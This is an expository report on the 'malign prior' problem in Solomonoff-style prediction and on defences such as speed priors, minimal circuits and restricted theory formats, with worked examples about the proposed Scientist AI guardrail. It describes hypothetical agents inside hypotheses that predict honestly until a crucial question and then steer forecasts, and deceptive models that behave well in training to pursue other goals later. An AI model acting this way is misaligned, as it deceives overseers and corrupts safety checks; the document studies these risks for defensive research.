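# Speed priors, minimal circuits and restricted theory formats as defences against malign hypotheses

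## How a predictor weighs hypotheses, and what makes one malign

A system can make predictions by taking a weighted average of the predictions of many hypotheses. In an idealised version, used since the 1960s as a theoretical model of learning from experience, the hypotheses are all the programs a computer can run. One weakness of this model is that a program can contain a simulated agent with its own aims. The agent could predict accurately to keep its program's weight high, then make a false prediction when doing so serves its aims. Such a hypothesis is called malign. This problem matters beyond theory because some proposals for trustworthy AI would train a neural network to approximate the weighted average.

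Most of the proposed defences alter the weights or shorten the list of admissible hypotheses, so the arithmetic of weighting comes first.

### Averaging over hypotheses

Take a growing sequence of zeros and ones. A hypothesis is any rule that assigns a probability to each possible next digit. In the standard definition, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out, each hypothesis μᵢ has a positive starting weight w(i), the weights add up to at most 1, and the Bayesian mixture gives a sequence x the probability

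ξ(x) = Σᵢ w(i) · μᵢ(x)

The predicted probability of a given next digit is the mixture's probability for x followed by that digit, divided by its probability for x. This equals a weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. After each digit, the predictor updates the weights by Bayes' rule: it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observed digit, then divides all the weights by their sum. The weights before any data are the prior, and the updated weights are the posterior.

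Suppose a mixture contains two hypotheses about a coin. The first gives heads a probability of 0.5 and starts with weight 0.8. The second gives heads a probability of 0.9 and starts with weight 0.2. The mixture's first forecast of heads is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58. If the coin lands heads, each hypothesis's new weight is its share of that sum, about 0.69 for the first and 0.31 for the second. The forecast of heads for the next toss rises to about 0.62.

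People find this method attractive because of two theorems. The first is that if the process that generates the data is among the hypotheses, the mixture's predictions converge, with probability 1, on the true probabilities. The second concerns a predictor's loss, which for each digit is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to that digit. On any sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most −log₂ w(i), where w(i) is the hypothesis's starting weight. For a starting weight of 1/1024, this bound is ten bits, however long the sequence.

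The theorem limits the total loss but not how it is distributed across predictions. Ten bits of loss is negligible when spread over a million predictions, but a predictor can also lose ten bits at once by giving a probability of 1/1024 to something that then happens. The theorem therefore does not rule out a hypothesis that behaves perfectly except on the one question that matters.

### Description length and the universal prior

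The starting weights have to come from somewhere. Ray Solomonoff's proposal, published in 1964, takes them from description length, the number of bits needed to write a hypothesis down in a fixed language. Fix a universal computer, one that can run any program, and define

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

This sum is the universal prior. Strictly, it includes only minimal programs, those with no shorter initial piece that already yields x. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

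Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) illustrates prediction with the string 0101 by comparing the prior's probability for 01010 with its probability for 01011. To use invented program lengths, suppose only three programs print output beginning with 0101. A 6-bit program repeats 01 forever, a 9-bit program prints 0101 and then only ones, and a 10-bit program prints 0101 and then only zeros. Their weights are 16/1024, 2/1024 and 1/1024, so M(0101) = 19/1024. The 6-bit and 10-bit programs print a zero next, so the predicted probability of a zero is 17/19, or about 89%.

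Some programs never print another digit after printing x, so the probabilities of the two continuations of x can add up to less than the probability of x. Mathematicians call such an assignment of probabilities a semi-measure.

Nobody can compute M either, because prediction with M learns every computable sequence and no computable predictor can do that. Given any computable predictor, one can build a computable sequence that it never learns, by choosing at each step a digit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half.

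The weights also depend on the choice of universal computer. Xu reports that the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid world in which complex patterns evolve, take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes to write, depending on the machine. The gap between 6 and 96 bytes is 720 bits, which changes the prior weight by a factor of 2^720. Any universal computer can simulate another by adding a fixed number of bits to each program, but that number can be arbitrarily large.

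The universal prior is often presented as a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains why the prior predicts well. The convergence theorem requires only that every hypothesis start with some positive weight, not that shorter programs get more. A designer can therefore shift fixed weights from one hypothesis to another for safety, and the only penalty is slower learning. Deleting a hypothesis is more serious, because the convergence guarantee then no longer holds in any world where that hypothesis is true.

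### Describing an agent, being steered by one, and becoming one

Agents can enter a predictor in three ways, and arguments in this area often slide between them.

A hypothesis may describe an agent. For example, a good theory of a company's accounts might include a dishonest bookkeeper and correctly predict both false entries in the ledger and a shortage of cash in the bank. Nothing is wrong with such a hypothesis, because a predictor needs to represent liars to predict people well.

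A hypothesis may instead be steered by an agent. Here the program simulates a world whose inhabitants work out that somebody elsewhere is reading part of the program's output as a forecast, and they choose that output accordingly. The post *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a use of prediction that would give them a motive. People feed the predictor bits from a sensor and ask it for the next ones, which a person in a sealed room will produce after a year's thought. The people outside want the conclusion now because they intend to act on it, so whoever controls the forecast controls what they do. The argument that such programs might carry real weight under the universal prior depends on how few bits it takes to specify a simple world that gives rise to intelligent life.

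One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine that the agent had different aims and check which predictions would change. If the bookkeeper were honest, the theory's forecast of the ledger would change, but its forecast of the next eclipse would not. If the inhabitants of the simulated world wanted something different, any forecast might change, including forecasts of things that no agent in the real world could influence.

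The line between malign hypotheses and others is not perfectly clear. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth recalls an earlier doubt about the whole idea. If the universal prior gives serious weight to the possibility that its data come from a simulation whose owners will interfere, perhaps people should too, in which case the prediction is sound reasoning and not the result of an attack. Wyeth has since moved some way from this view, but it remains a fair challenge to anyone who calls a hypothesis malign merely because its predictions are strange. This report calls a hypothesis malign only if an agent inside it chooses predictions to serve its own aims.

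The last case concerns the trained system itself rather than its hypotheses. A deceptive model is a neural network that performs well in training because doing so serves some different goal, which it pursues once conditions change. The term is narrower than ordinary goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that happens to fit the training examples but later diverges from the intended one, with no strategy involved.

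Malign hypotheses and deceptive models need different remedies. A malign hypothesis is a fault in the ideal calculation, and unlimited computing power would not remove it. Deception is a fault in a particular network, which can arise even when the calculation the network should imitate is harmless. If a malign hypothesis dominates the posterior, even a network that is not deceptive will reproduce the steered predictions when it copies the posterior faithfully.

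### Two hypotheses that agree on everything so far

Suppose the person in the sealed room is asked whether a new machine is safe to switch on, and after a year will write "no". The predictor has only two hypotheses, which assigned identical probabilities to every earlier observation. The honest one gives "yes" a probability of 1%, while the malign one, which contains an agent that wants the machine running, gives it 99%.

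If both hypotheses have given every past observation the same probability, Bayes' rule has multiplied their weights by the same numbers, and the ratio between the weights is what it was at the start. The predictor's forecast about the machine then depends only on the prior, which under the universal prior means it depends on which program is shorter. Extra tests help only if the agent mistakes a test for the occasion it is waiting for.

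| Length of the malign hypothesis, compared with the honest one | Its weight before the question | Mixture's forecast of "yes" | Its weight after the answer "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits longer | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.001% |
| the same | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 3 bits shorter | 89% | 88% | 7.5% |

The last column shows the correction from the evidence, which arrives a year late. If people switched the machine on in the meantime, the correction comes too late to help them. The bound on total loss holds throughout. In the bottom row the honest hypothesis starts with a weight of one ninth, so the mixture can lose at most 3.2 bits more than that hypothesis does, and this one question accounts for nearly all of the 3.2 bits.

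However, the agent has to match the honest predictions exactly, which is difficult. If its predictions were worse by a thousandth of a bit per observation, it would lose a thousand bits over a million observations, enough to cancel an advantage of a few bits from having a shorter description. A malign hypothesis is therefore dangerous only if the agent inside it predicts the real world extremely well. That takes a great deal of computation, which the universal prior does not penalise.

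### The Scientist AI

Much of this matters in practice because *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Bayesian system, called Scientist AI. It would explain and predict without pursuing goals. People could use it for research or as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high. It is the main concrete design on which to test the defences.

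The design has two parts, a world model and an inference network. The world model proposes causal theories and weights them. Each theory is a graph of small mechanisms that link a statement to its direct causes. A theory's weight is proportional to its prior times the probability it gives to the data, and the prior falls exponentially with description length. The inference network takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns a probability for Y. It should return the average of the probabilities that all the theories give Y, weighted by their posteriors. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the network learns to approximate it, largely from synthetic examples that the world model generates.

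The reason for the split is that describing how a world works can be far easier than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but strong play takes a large neural network. Bengio and colleagues expect physics to be similar, with short equations whose consequences take a great deal of computation to work out. They also stress that the training target is unique, since any consistent question has one correct probability given the prior and the data. More computing power should bring the network closer to that probability.

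The system must also distinguish claims from facts. It observes that someone wrote a sentence, and treats the sentence's truth as a hidden variable that may have caused them to write it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview from LawZero, which is developing the system, gives the example of Ptolemy. He wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, which is false, but it is true that he wrote it. The overview renames the system's parts as a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and a neutral estimator, which assigns the probabilities. It also leaves more of the world model implicit in the estimator, and the generator extracts readable fragments of it.

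Fornasiere and colleagues want the system to average across theories that fit all past observations equally well, rather than settle on one, and this gives the design some protection. In the machine example, suppose a guardrail blocks anything whose average chance of harm exceeds 5%. If the malign theory is as short as the honest one, the average is 50% and the guardrail blocks the machine. If the malign theory is four bits shorter, the average is 6.8% and the machine is still blocked. At five bits shorter, the average is 4.0% and the machine goes ahead. The honest theory can therefore prevent the harm even when it is heavily outweighed, but not if the malign theory is more than a few bits shorter.

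In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues bet that malign theories will have lower priors than honest ones, because ten bits of instructions for a hidden agenda would cut a theory's prior by a factor of 1,024. The standard reply, found in Xu's essay, is that an agent clever enough to think of the strategy itself doesn't need those instructions in its program. Bengio and colleagues also call for more research on the threat.

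*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later and more formal paper, distinguishes between predicting agents and being an agent. It argues that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being malicious itself. If such a model came to dominate, people could discover it by querying the system's explanations, and the guardrail would become stricter because the model would predict harm. The paper deals separately with a hostile process hidden in the network's weights, which it treats as a departure from the posterior, and says that training penalises such departures.

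This is convincing for agents that a theory describes, but much weaker for an agent that chooses a theory's outputs, because the estimate of harm is one of those outputs. The paper's safety theorem doesn't solve this problem, because it measures danger using the posterior's own probabilities, which a malign hypothesis would have corrupted.

Three kinds of defence are meant to keep a malign hypothesis from gaining weight or from hiding. Speed priors penalise a hypothesis for the computation it uses as well as for its length, so one that simulates a whole civilisation to predict a single sensor incurs a large penalty. In related work, researchers ask whether the smallest circuit that solves a task could still be deceptive. Restricted theory formats allow only theories written as readable programs or causal graphs, in which an agent should be harder to conceal. Named agent variables add the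 requirement that every agent in a theory appear as an explicit, labelled variable, so that the agent's statements count as evidence about that agent and never pass directly into the system's answers.

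## Why the simplest hypotheses may include malign ones

The case for needing such defences goes back to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Christiano argued that malign hypotheses would probably make up the largest part of the universal prior whenever people used it for an important decision. Xu's essay restates the argument and adds examples and estimates. It has four premises:

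1. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent agents arise.
2. Some of those agents want to influence people elsewhere who rely on the prior.
3. They can work out which part of their universe the program outputs, and who will read it.
4. Together, their programs weigh as much as the honest hypothesis, or more.

### Short programs with agents in them

The shortest program for a task can work indirectly. Xu imagines a version of Python in which every letter outside quotation marks must be written ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to spell out one command, "exec", which runs quoted text as ordinary Python, and put the real program inside the quotes. This bypasses any safety features the new language had. A program that simulates a universe and lets its inhabitants make the predictions would be indirect in the same way.

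Xu estimates that such a hypothesis could take up perhaps 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. Xu counts about 4 bytes for the rules of the Game of Life, 8 for a starting pattern on an eight-by-eight grid, and 2 for a rule that reads one cell at regular intervals.

The 8-byte figure is weak. Xu's evidence that so small a pattern could lead to intelligent life is a ten-cell pattern that grows forever and, in a variant of the game, a twelve-cell pattern that copies itself. Growth and copying are much simpler than intelligence. But the premise doesn't depend on this estimate, and it is the hardest of the four to reject. Our own universe produced agents, so if a program can simulate it, the shortest program for a universe with agents is at most as long as the program for ours. An honest hypothesis that works by simulating our physics has to include that program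 too. The hypothesis could instead describe only the Earth, or a single room, but Xu expects a planet's starting conditions to take more bits than a universe's.

### Why agents would interfere

Agents who discover that their physics is simple can infer that a short program generates their universe, and therefore that their behaviour affects the prior. In Xu's toy example, a program simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. People could control that program's output by moving iron. The program is too long to have much weight, but inhabitants of a simpler universe could look for shorter ones to control. This would give them influence over decisions elsewhere, such as which program somebody should write and run next.

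To exert such influence, the agents must study other universes in detail, using computing power that they could use for things they value. Xu replies that the computing power needed grows little with the number of universes they influence, and that this number is large. Another objection is that agents with opposed aims would cancel each other out and, foreseeing this, would not try. Xu answers that one simple universe may dominate, because longer programs get so much less weight, and that a hundred equal rivals could each act with a probability of 1%. Cancelling would not restore the honest forecast either. If half the steered weight went to "yes" and half to "no", the forecast for a question whose honest answer is 1% would be near 50%.

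Perhaps nobody would care enough to try. Wyeth suspects that wanting to influence every mathematically possible universe rests on a philosophical mistake. But the rarity of attempts is a weaker defence than it may seem. If only one civilisation in a thousand tries, the combined weight of the malign hypotheses falls by a factor of a thousand, or about ten bits. If only one in a billion tries, it falls by about 30 bits.

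### Guessing what the program outputs

A program outputs only a tiny part of what happens in the universe it simulates, and the agents have to control that part. Xu suggests they would look for the places simplest to describe. In the Game of Life, for example, a cell that was alive at the start is easier to specify than most others. The agents could also send the same message through many such places at once.

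Timing is one difficulty, because the simplest rule starts reading at the first moment, long before any agents exist. By the time they evolve, the program has output a long string of digits that don't match the data. However, "start reading at step N" need not add many bits, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. The honest hypothesis also has to specify a starting time.

A more serious difficulty is that the inhabitants cannot observe the output. The program can be modelled as a machine with a working memory, which contains the universe, and a separate tape on which it can only write. Nothing on the tape affects the memory, so the inhabitants cannot find out by experiment what the machine writes. For every machine that writes 1 when some event occurs, an equally simple machine writes 0, so the inhabitants can only guess which their own machine does.

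Yet guessing may be enough. Bayes' rule removes the hypotheses in which the agents guess wrong, because the output fails to match the data, and leaves those in which they guess right. If they guess right in one machine out of 2^40, the penalty is 40 bits. These hypotheses compete with the machines that happen to output the readings of one particular camera on Earth. Nobody designed that camera to be easy to find from outside the universe, whereas the agents have tried to be easy to find. A central question in the argument is whether trying helps when they know so little about the tape.

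### A prior that nobody can compute

The agents must also know who reads their output and what decision depends on it. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), objects that no computable universe contains anyone who uses the universal prior, because the prior is uncomputable. The agents could find only people who use a computable approximation, and influence over the prior may not carry over to the approximation.

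Speed is also a problem for the agents. The approximation would have to run the agents' own universe among its programs, so agents who simulate its user are also simulating themselves. Their simulation runs more slowly than their own universe because it must include the rest of the user's universe too. By the time it reaches the moment when the user reads their output, that moment is already in their past. Practical people would also choose an approximation that favours fast programs, which would give little weight to a program that simulates whole galaxies. nostalgebraist concludes that the agents can study some priors, but can influence only one that they cannot study.

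One commenter under the post compares the agents to an expert, one of ten advising a government, who can guess what officials will find convincing without building a copy of the government. Reasoning can likewise reach an answer before a slow simulation does. The commenter also points to reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about randomised programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The oracle's answers are based on probabilities that remain correct after the programs have responded to them. Another commenter objects that if the agents' message depends on the oracle's answer, the only consistent message may be random noise. The first commenter replies that if only two out of 2^100 possible actions are consistent, the oracle has still narrowed the choice by 99 bits. Both thought the question needed a formal model, but neither supplied one.

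This is the best objection to the argument as Christiano and Xu state it, and Sterkenburg gives a reason to take it seriously. A computer can produce a series of estimates that eventually settles on the universal prior's forecast, but nobody can tell how close the current estimate is. Anyone who needs an answer has to stop the computation at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor that no longer learns every computable pattern. Whether such a predictor contains malign hypotheses depends on which programs it runs before stopping.

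### The two hypotheses in bits

Suppose all the same that the agents can do what the argument requires. Do their programs carry enough weight to matter? The cryptographer Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, splits the length of the honest hypothesis into three parts:

length = K(laws) + K(starting conditions, given the laws) + K(pointer to the observer, given both)

Here K is the length of the shortest description. The pointer is needed because the laws of physics generate a whole universe, while the data come from one sensor in it. The observable universe has a volume of about 3.6 × 10^80 cubic metres and is about 4.4 × 10^17 seconds old, so a pointer that simply gives the address of one cubic metre and one second takes roughly 330 bits, though a cleverer description might be shorter.

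The agents' hypothesis has no such pointer, but it needs bits for other things. Suppose that across all universes people make 10^30 decisions with some version of the universal prior. Choosing one of them takes 100 bits, but the agents can ignore most of them. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the agents' own universe, which removes 20 to 30 bits. Xu also guesses that one decision in a thousand is important, which removes another ten. If the first reduction is 30 bits, 60 bits remain. The other figures below are invented.

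| Item | Honest hypothesis | Agents' hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 200 | 200 |
| Address of the sensor | 330 | none |
| Correct guess about what the program outputs | none | 40 |
| One civilisation in a thousand tries | none | 10 |
| Choice of this decision as the target | none | 60 |
| Total | 530 | 310 |

On these figures, the agents' hypothesis outweighs the honest one by a factor of 2^220. The agents gain this advantage by targeting only people who make important decisions, so their hypothesis needs no extra bits for most of the sensor's address. The result is fragile, because if a correct guess about the output takes 400 bits instead of 40, the honest hypothesis outweighs the agents' by a factor of 2^140.

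An honest program could use the same shortcut by simulating our universe, searching for places where somebody uses the prior to decide something important, and outputting the data found there, with no agent choosing anything. If it also needs 60 bits to pick the right decision, it beats the agents only if the search instructions fit into fewer than 50 bits, about the size of six typed letters. Defining "important decision" in code would surely take more than that, whereas the agents work out the idea for themselves. But the 50-bit limit depends on how many bits guessing is assumed to take. If guessing takes 400 bits, the instructions can be as long as 410.

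Xu also argues, more loosely, that the data identifying an important decision amount to at least a megabyte, so any program that fits them must be at least that long, while a program for a universe with agents is far shorter. This is a mistake, because short laws can generate a great deal of data, so a program can be much shorter than the data it fits. Wyeth doubts that the agents' hypothesis has a much higher prior probability than its rivals.

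### Changing the universal machine

All these lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, so the 220-bit lead disappears on some machines and is far larger on others. A designer could eliminate the lead by building the sensor's address into the machine, but would first need a complete description of our universe to specify that address.

Xu considers a less demanding trick, letting precise historical records determine the machine. Agents would then have to simulate that history to learn which version of the prior people use. On the figures above, this removes at most 30 of the 220 bits, because it only stops the agents from concentrating on versions that favour them. The trick also works only if detailed history takes them a lot of computation to simulate and different civilisations can't coordinate.

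Defenders of the universal prior usually say that versions built on different machines converge as data accumulate, and that computable approximations exist. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that these two defences are in tension, because the approximations need not converge. Someone using an approximation therefore can't rely on more data to correct an unlucky choice of machine.

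### Whether more data would expose the agents

A reviewer whose comments were published with Xu's essay argues that enough data must remove the problem because, under the convergence guarantee, agents that keep lying lose their weight. The reviewer adds that the guarantee fails in a world that reacts to the predictor's forecasts, since such a world depends on something uncomputable. On this view, malignity is a fault the prior has in particular environments, and a better theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict would fix it.

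A reply in the same discussion is that agents need to lie only about important decisions for which no feedback arrives in time, as in the example of the machine that is unsafe to switch on. That seems right for one-off decisions, but the reviewer has the better case on routine forecasts, such as tomorrow's weather.

Even a 220-bit lead would not last long if the agents predicted our observations carelessly. If they lost a thousandth of a bit per observation, the lead would be gone after 220,000 observations, which is fewer than the number of bits in an ordinary digital photograph. The agents would have to reproduce our world almost perfectly, so some versions of the argument have them run copies of it.

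### The argument as a simulation argument

David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), argues that the concern depends little on the universal prior and that a more general argument can replace it. Wei Dai's version, which Wyeth discusses, is about being in a simulation. A civilisation runs a trillion physical copies of our universe, each with hidden machinery that can alter crucial events. The copies predict our data perfectly until somebody intervenes. If each takes about as many bits to specify as the original, the original has about one trillionth of the weight. After an intervention, the simulators can start again from an untouched copy, so they never run out of copies.

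The number of copies matters less than it appears to, because picking out one of a trillion copies takes about 40 bits, which cancels the factor of a trillion. The comparison that matters, as in the table, is between the fraction of the weight of pointers into the simulators' universe that falls on copies of ours and the fraction of the weight of pointers into our universe that falls on the sensor.

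Wyeth lists further obstacles. Life has to evolve early in the simulators' universe, because specifying a very late time may take many bits, and the simulators need vast computing power. Moments with short descriptions also become rarer as time passes, so if no intervention occurs, a predictor should eventually reject the hypothesis that it is in such a simulation, though this could take many years.

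Wyeth's view changed partly because of a gap in the universal prior, which doesn't include the assumption that its data reach a computer inside the world. The prior doesn't favour a robot's sensor over the inside of a star as the source of the data, so the fact that they come from a sensor needs explaining. Simulators who care only about decision-makers would explain it. A second reviewer of Xu's essay generalises the point, expecting trouble for any powerful predictor that favours simple explanations, tests hypotheses directly against its own observations, and can reason about what distant civilisations would do, including predictors that use speed priors or neural networks. The reviewer would therefore remove the penalty for locating the observer, but according to one reply, the simulators would keep the advantage they get from choosing their targets.

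Several writers doubt that any of this matters in practice. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of LessWrong posts, lists Charlie Steiner's 2022 post "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." In 2025 Wyeth guessed that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. A commenter on Xu's essay argues that a predictor that runs agents much cleverer than itself is using its computing power badly, and that its designers should want to avoid this anyway. These are fair reasons to doubt that an ordinary neural network has the problem. They are less reassuring about Scientist AI, because Bengio and colleagues deliberately train it towards a Bayesian posterior whose prior depends on description length.

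### Which premise each defence attacks

Speed priors challenge the premise about combined weight, since they keep the short programs but give the slow ones less weight. Work on minimal circuits tests a stricter version of this idea, which uses the number of logic gates instead of description length.

Restricted theory formats are meant to exclude short programs for whole universes from the available hypotheses. They also make it harder for agents in those universes to find a usable output, because the forecast in a causal graph has to come from a variable with a stated meaning, whereas an arbitrary program can use a single cell of a simulated world. Naming agent variables is intended to prevent agents who control an output from also controlling the answer. None of these defences involves changing the agents' motives, which no designer in our universe could do.

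## What a speed prior is and what it charges for

A speed prior penalises a hypothesis for the computation it uses. In the oldest and best-understood speed priors, the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time. That logarithm is small even when the running time is astronomical, so the penalty may not be enough to rule out a hypothesis that simulates a whole civilisation.

### Levin's Kt

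The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity that counts both length and time:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of [length of p + log₂(number of steps p takes to print x)], over all programs p that print x

One extra bit of program length counts as much as a doubling of the running time. According to *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021), the Kt of a string of n digits lies between log₂ n and roughly n + log₂ n. The lower limit holds because writing n digits takes at least n steps, and the upper limit holds because a program can contain the string and copy it out. A million zeros have a Kt of about 20 bits plus the length of a very short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have a Kt of about a million bits.

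Levin's measure is computable, as *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) points out, but the length of the shortest description is not. The upper limit on its value leaves only finitely many programs that could do better and limits how long each can run, so a computer can try them all. Length alone sets no time limit, and there is no general way to tell whether a short program that is still running will eventually print the string.

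*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) illustrates the trade-off by plotting the length of the shortest program for some data against the number of steps allowed. With few steps, the program has to contain the data. As the limit rises, shorter programs can produce the data and the curve drops. Kt picks the point on the curve where length plus log time is lowest. Malign hypotheses are a worry when the curve has a large drop very far out, because the data then have a much shorter program that takes an enormous time to run.

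### Schmidhuber's Speed Prior

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber turned Levin's measure into a prior, first in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) and then in *The Speed Prior* (2002). The prior uses an algorithm called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase i, FAST runs every program of up to i bits for 2^(i − length) steps. In phase 3, for example, the two 1-bit programs get 4 steps each, the four 2-bit programs get 2 each and the eight 3-bit programs get 1 each, for a total of 24 steps. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before. A program finishes in the first phase whose number is at least the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time.

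The prior then halves the weight of each successive phase:

S(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−i) · Sᵢ(x), where Sᵢ(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x in phase i

An equivalent procedure uses coin tosses. It starts with a small time budget and keeps doubling it until the coin lands heads. It then runs a computer whose program is initially blank. Each time the computer has to read another bit of its program, the procedure tosses the coin to choose that bit and halves the budget. S(x) is the probability that the output begins with x.

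Schmidhuber justified the prior by postulating that the data no method can compute within t steps should together have a probability at most inversely proportional to t (Schmidhuber, 2003, *The New AI*). All the data that take more than a million steps would then share a probability of at most about one millionth. In the Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior*, he compares this to an ordinary computer, where most files take microseconds to compute and very few take days. He intended the prior for physics, and used it to predict that apparently random events, such as radioactive decay, follow some fast hidden algorithm and that large-scale quantum computers will not work well.

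The postulate gives limited protection against malign hypotheses, because it concerns data that are slow to compute by any method. If an honest program prints the past data quickly, those data are fast to compute, even if a malign program takes a long time to produce them.

Schmidhuber also proved that if some program prints the first n digits of the data within f(n) steps, then programs whose running time grows faster than f(n) lose all their influence as n increases. The theorem doesn't cover programs that are slower by a fixed factor, however large. A simulated universe that outputs digits at a steady rate, taking 10^90 times as many steps per digit as the benign program, incurs an extra penalty of only about 299 bits. The theorem can also fail to rule out simulations inside simulations. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* notes that observers who run FAST inside one of FAST's own universes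 may do so with only a constant slowdown.

### The 2016 variant and its guarantees

Nobody had shown how well a speed prior predicts in general until Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed Schmidhuber's version and a simpler one of their own. Up to a constant factor, the two are:

- Schmidhuber's Speed Prior: Σ 2^(−2 × length of p) / (steps p takes to print x)
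- The 2016 variant: Σ 2^(−length of p) / (steps p takes to print x)

Schmidhuber's version penalises program length twice. In the coin-tossing procedure, each additional program bit has to come up correctly, which halves the probability. Each bit also halves the time budget, so the initial budget must be twice as large, which halves the probability again. Relative to length, Schmidhuber's prior therefore penalises time only half as much as the 2016 variant does.

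The guarantee for the variant covers any process whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits. Each prediction incurs a loss between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. Over n digits, the predictor's expected loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the true probabilities by at most

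2D + 2√(L × D)

where L is the informed predictor's loss and D grows like log n. If the process involves no chance, L is zero and the number of mistakes grows only logarithmically. The logarithm comes from the charge for time. A program that takes n² steps to print n digits has its weight divided by n², which amounts to 40 bits after a million digits.

For Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, Filan and colleagues proved the logarithmic limit only for deterministic data. A program that prints random data needs extra bits to specify the outcome of each chance event. The prior penalises those bits twice, which produces a shortfall that grows in proportion to the amount of data. They suspect the general guarantee is false for this prior, but left the question open.

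Schmidhuber's version is easier to compute. Approximating it to any fixed relative accuracy takes time exponential in the length of the data, while the variant takes doubly exponential time. In both cases, the computer runs FAST until the remaining phases contribute too little to matter. Under Schmidhuber's prior, everything after phase k adds at most 2^(−k). Under the variant, the proof limits the remainder only to about 2/k, because many long programs might finish quickly, so the computer has to run far more phases.

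Neither prior is computable in polynomial time, for much the same reason that the universal prior is not computable at all. When the data come from a polynomial-time program, Schmidhuber's version can be approximated in polynomial time and the variant in exponential time.

### What a slow program costs

To see whether these penalties would stop a simulated civilisation, suppose a malign hypothesis takes 500 bits to write, which is within the range given in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, and runs for 10^120 steps. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* gives that figure as the most elementary operations our universe can have performed in its history. Suppose the honest hypothesis takes 1,000 bits and runs for 2^30 steps, about a billion. It must be a shortcut, such as a set of regularities about weather or people, because an honest hypothesis that simulated the universe from its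 beginning would be as slow as the malign one. A time penalty would then affect both equally, and the malign hypothesis would keep its lead.

The logarithm of 10^120 is about 399, so the costs in bits are as follows.

| Charge | Malign, slow program | Honest, fast program | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only (universal prior) | 500 | 1,000 | malign, by 500 |
| Length twice, plus log time (Schmidhuber's Speed Prior) | 1,399 | 2,030 | malign, by 631 |
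| Length plus log time (Levin's Kt and the 2016 variant) | 899 | 1,030 | malign, by 131 |
| Length plus twice log time | 1,297 | 1,060 | honest, by 237 |
| Length plus one bit per billion steps | about 10^111 | 1,001 | honest, by about 10^111 |

Under Levin's measure, running a program for as many steps as our universe has had so far adds only 399 bits. The honest program's own running time adds 30 bits, so the time penalty can offset at most 369 bits of its extra length, and it is 500 bits longer than the malign program. Schmidhuber's Speed Prior gives the malign program a larger lead than the universal prior does, because doubling the penalty for length has more effect here than adding a penalty for time.

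If the charge is instead proportional to time, any rate above 5 × 10^−118 bits per step puts the honest program ahead. But a proportional charge weakens the guarantee on prediction. At one bit per billion steps, an honest program that takes a thousand steps per digit loses a millionth of a bit of weight with every digit. Filan and colleagues observe that a prior whose shortfall grows exponentially with the data can predict badly, and losing bits at a steady rate per digit produces such a shortfall.

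There are two ways around this. One is to penalize the computation behind each answer instead of the whole history. The penalty is then fixed from the start, so the ordinary limit on a mixture's total loss applies. The other is a larger logarithmic penalty, as in the fourth row. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* describes Kt as one point on a continuum of measures that combine length and log time in different proportions. In this example, a penalty of 1.36 bits per doubling of time would put the honest program ahead, and D would still grow only logarithmically. But if the malign program took 300 bits instead of 500, the required penalty would rise to 1.9 bits, so choosing the penalty depends on knowing roughly how short malign programs can be.

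The comparison is also idealised, because nobody could run FAST long enough for either program to finish. A computer that performed 10^120 steps would complete about 389 phases, and the two programs finish in phases 899 and 1,030.

### The looser meaning in alignment writing

Writers on AI alignment usually use "speed prior" more broadly, for any preference for models that compute less, whether it comes from a penalty in training or a limit on a network's size. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a 2022 forum post, considers converting a neural network into a Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer, and counting its steps on an average input. The post treats circuit size and circuit depth as separate priors, but other writers call these speed priors too. It also says that a preference for speed always acts together with one for simplicity, because training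 already favours simple programs. It therefore compares models by setting how many steps of computation count as much as one bit of description.

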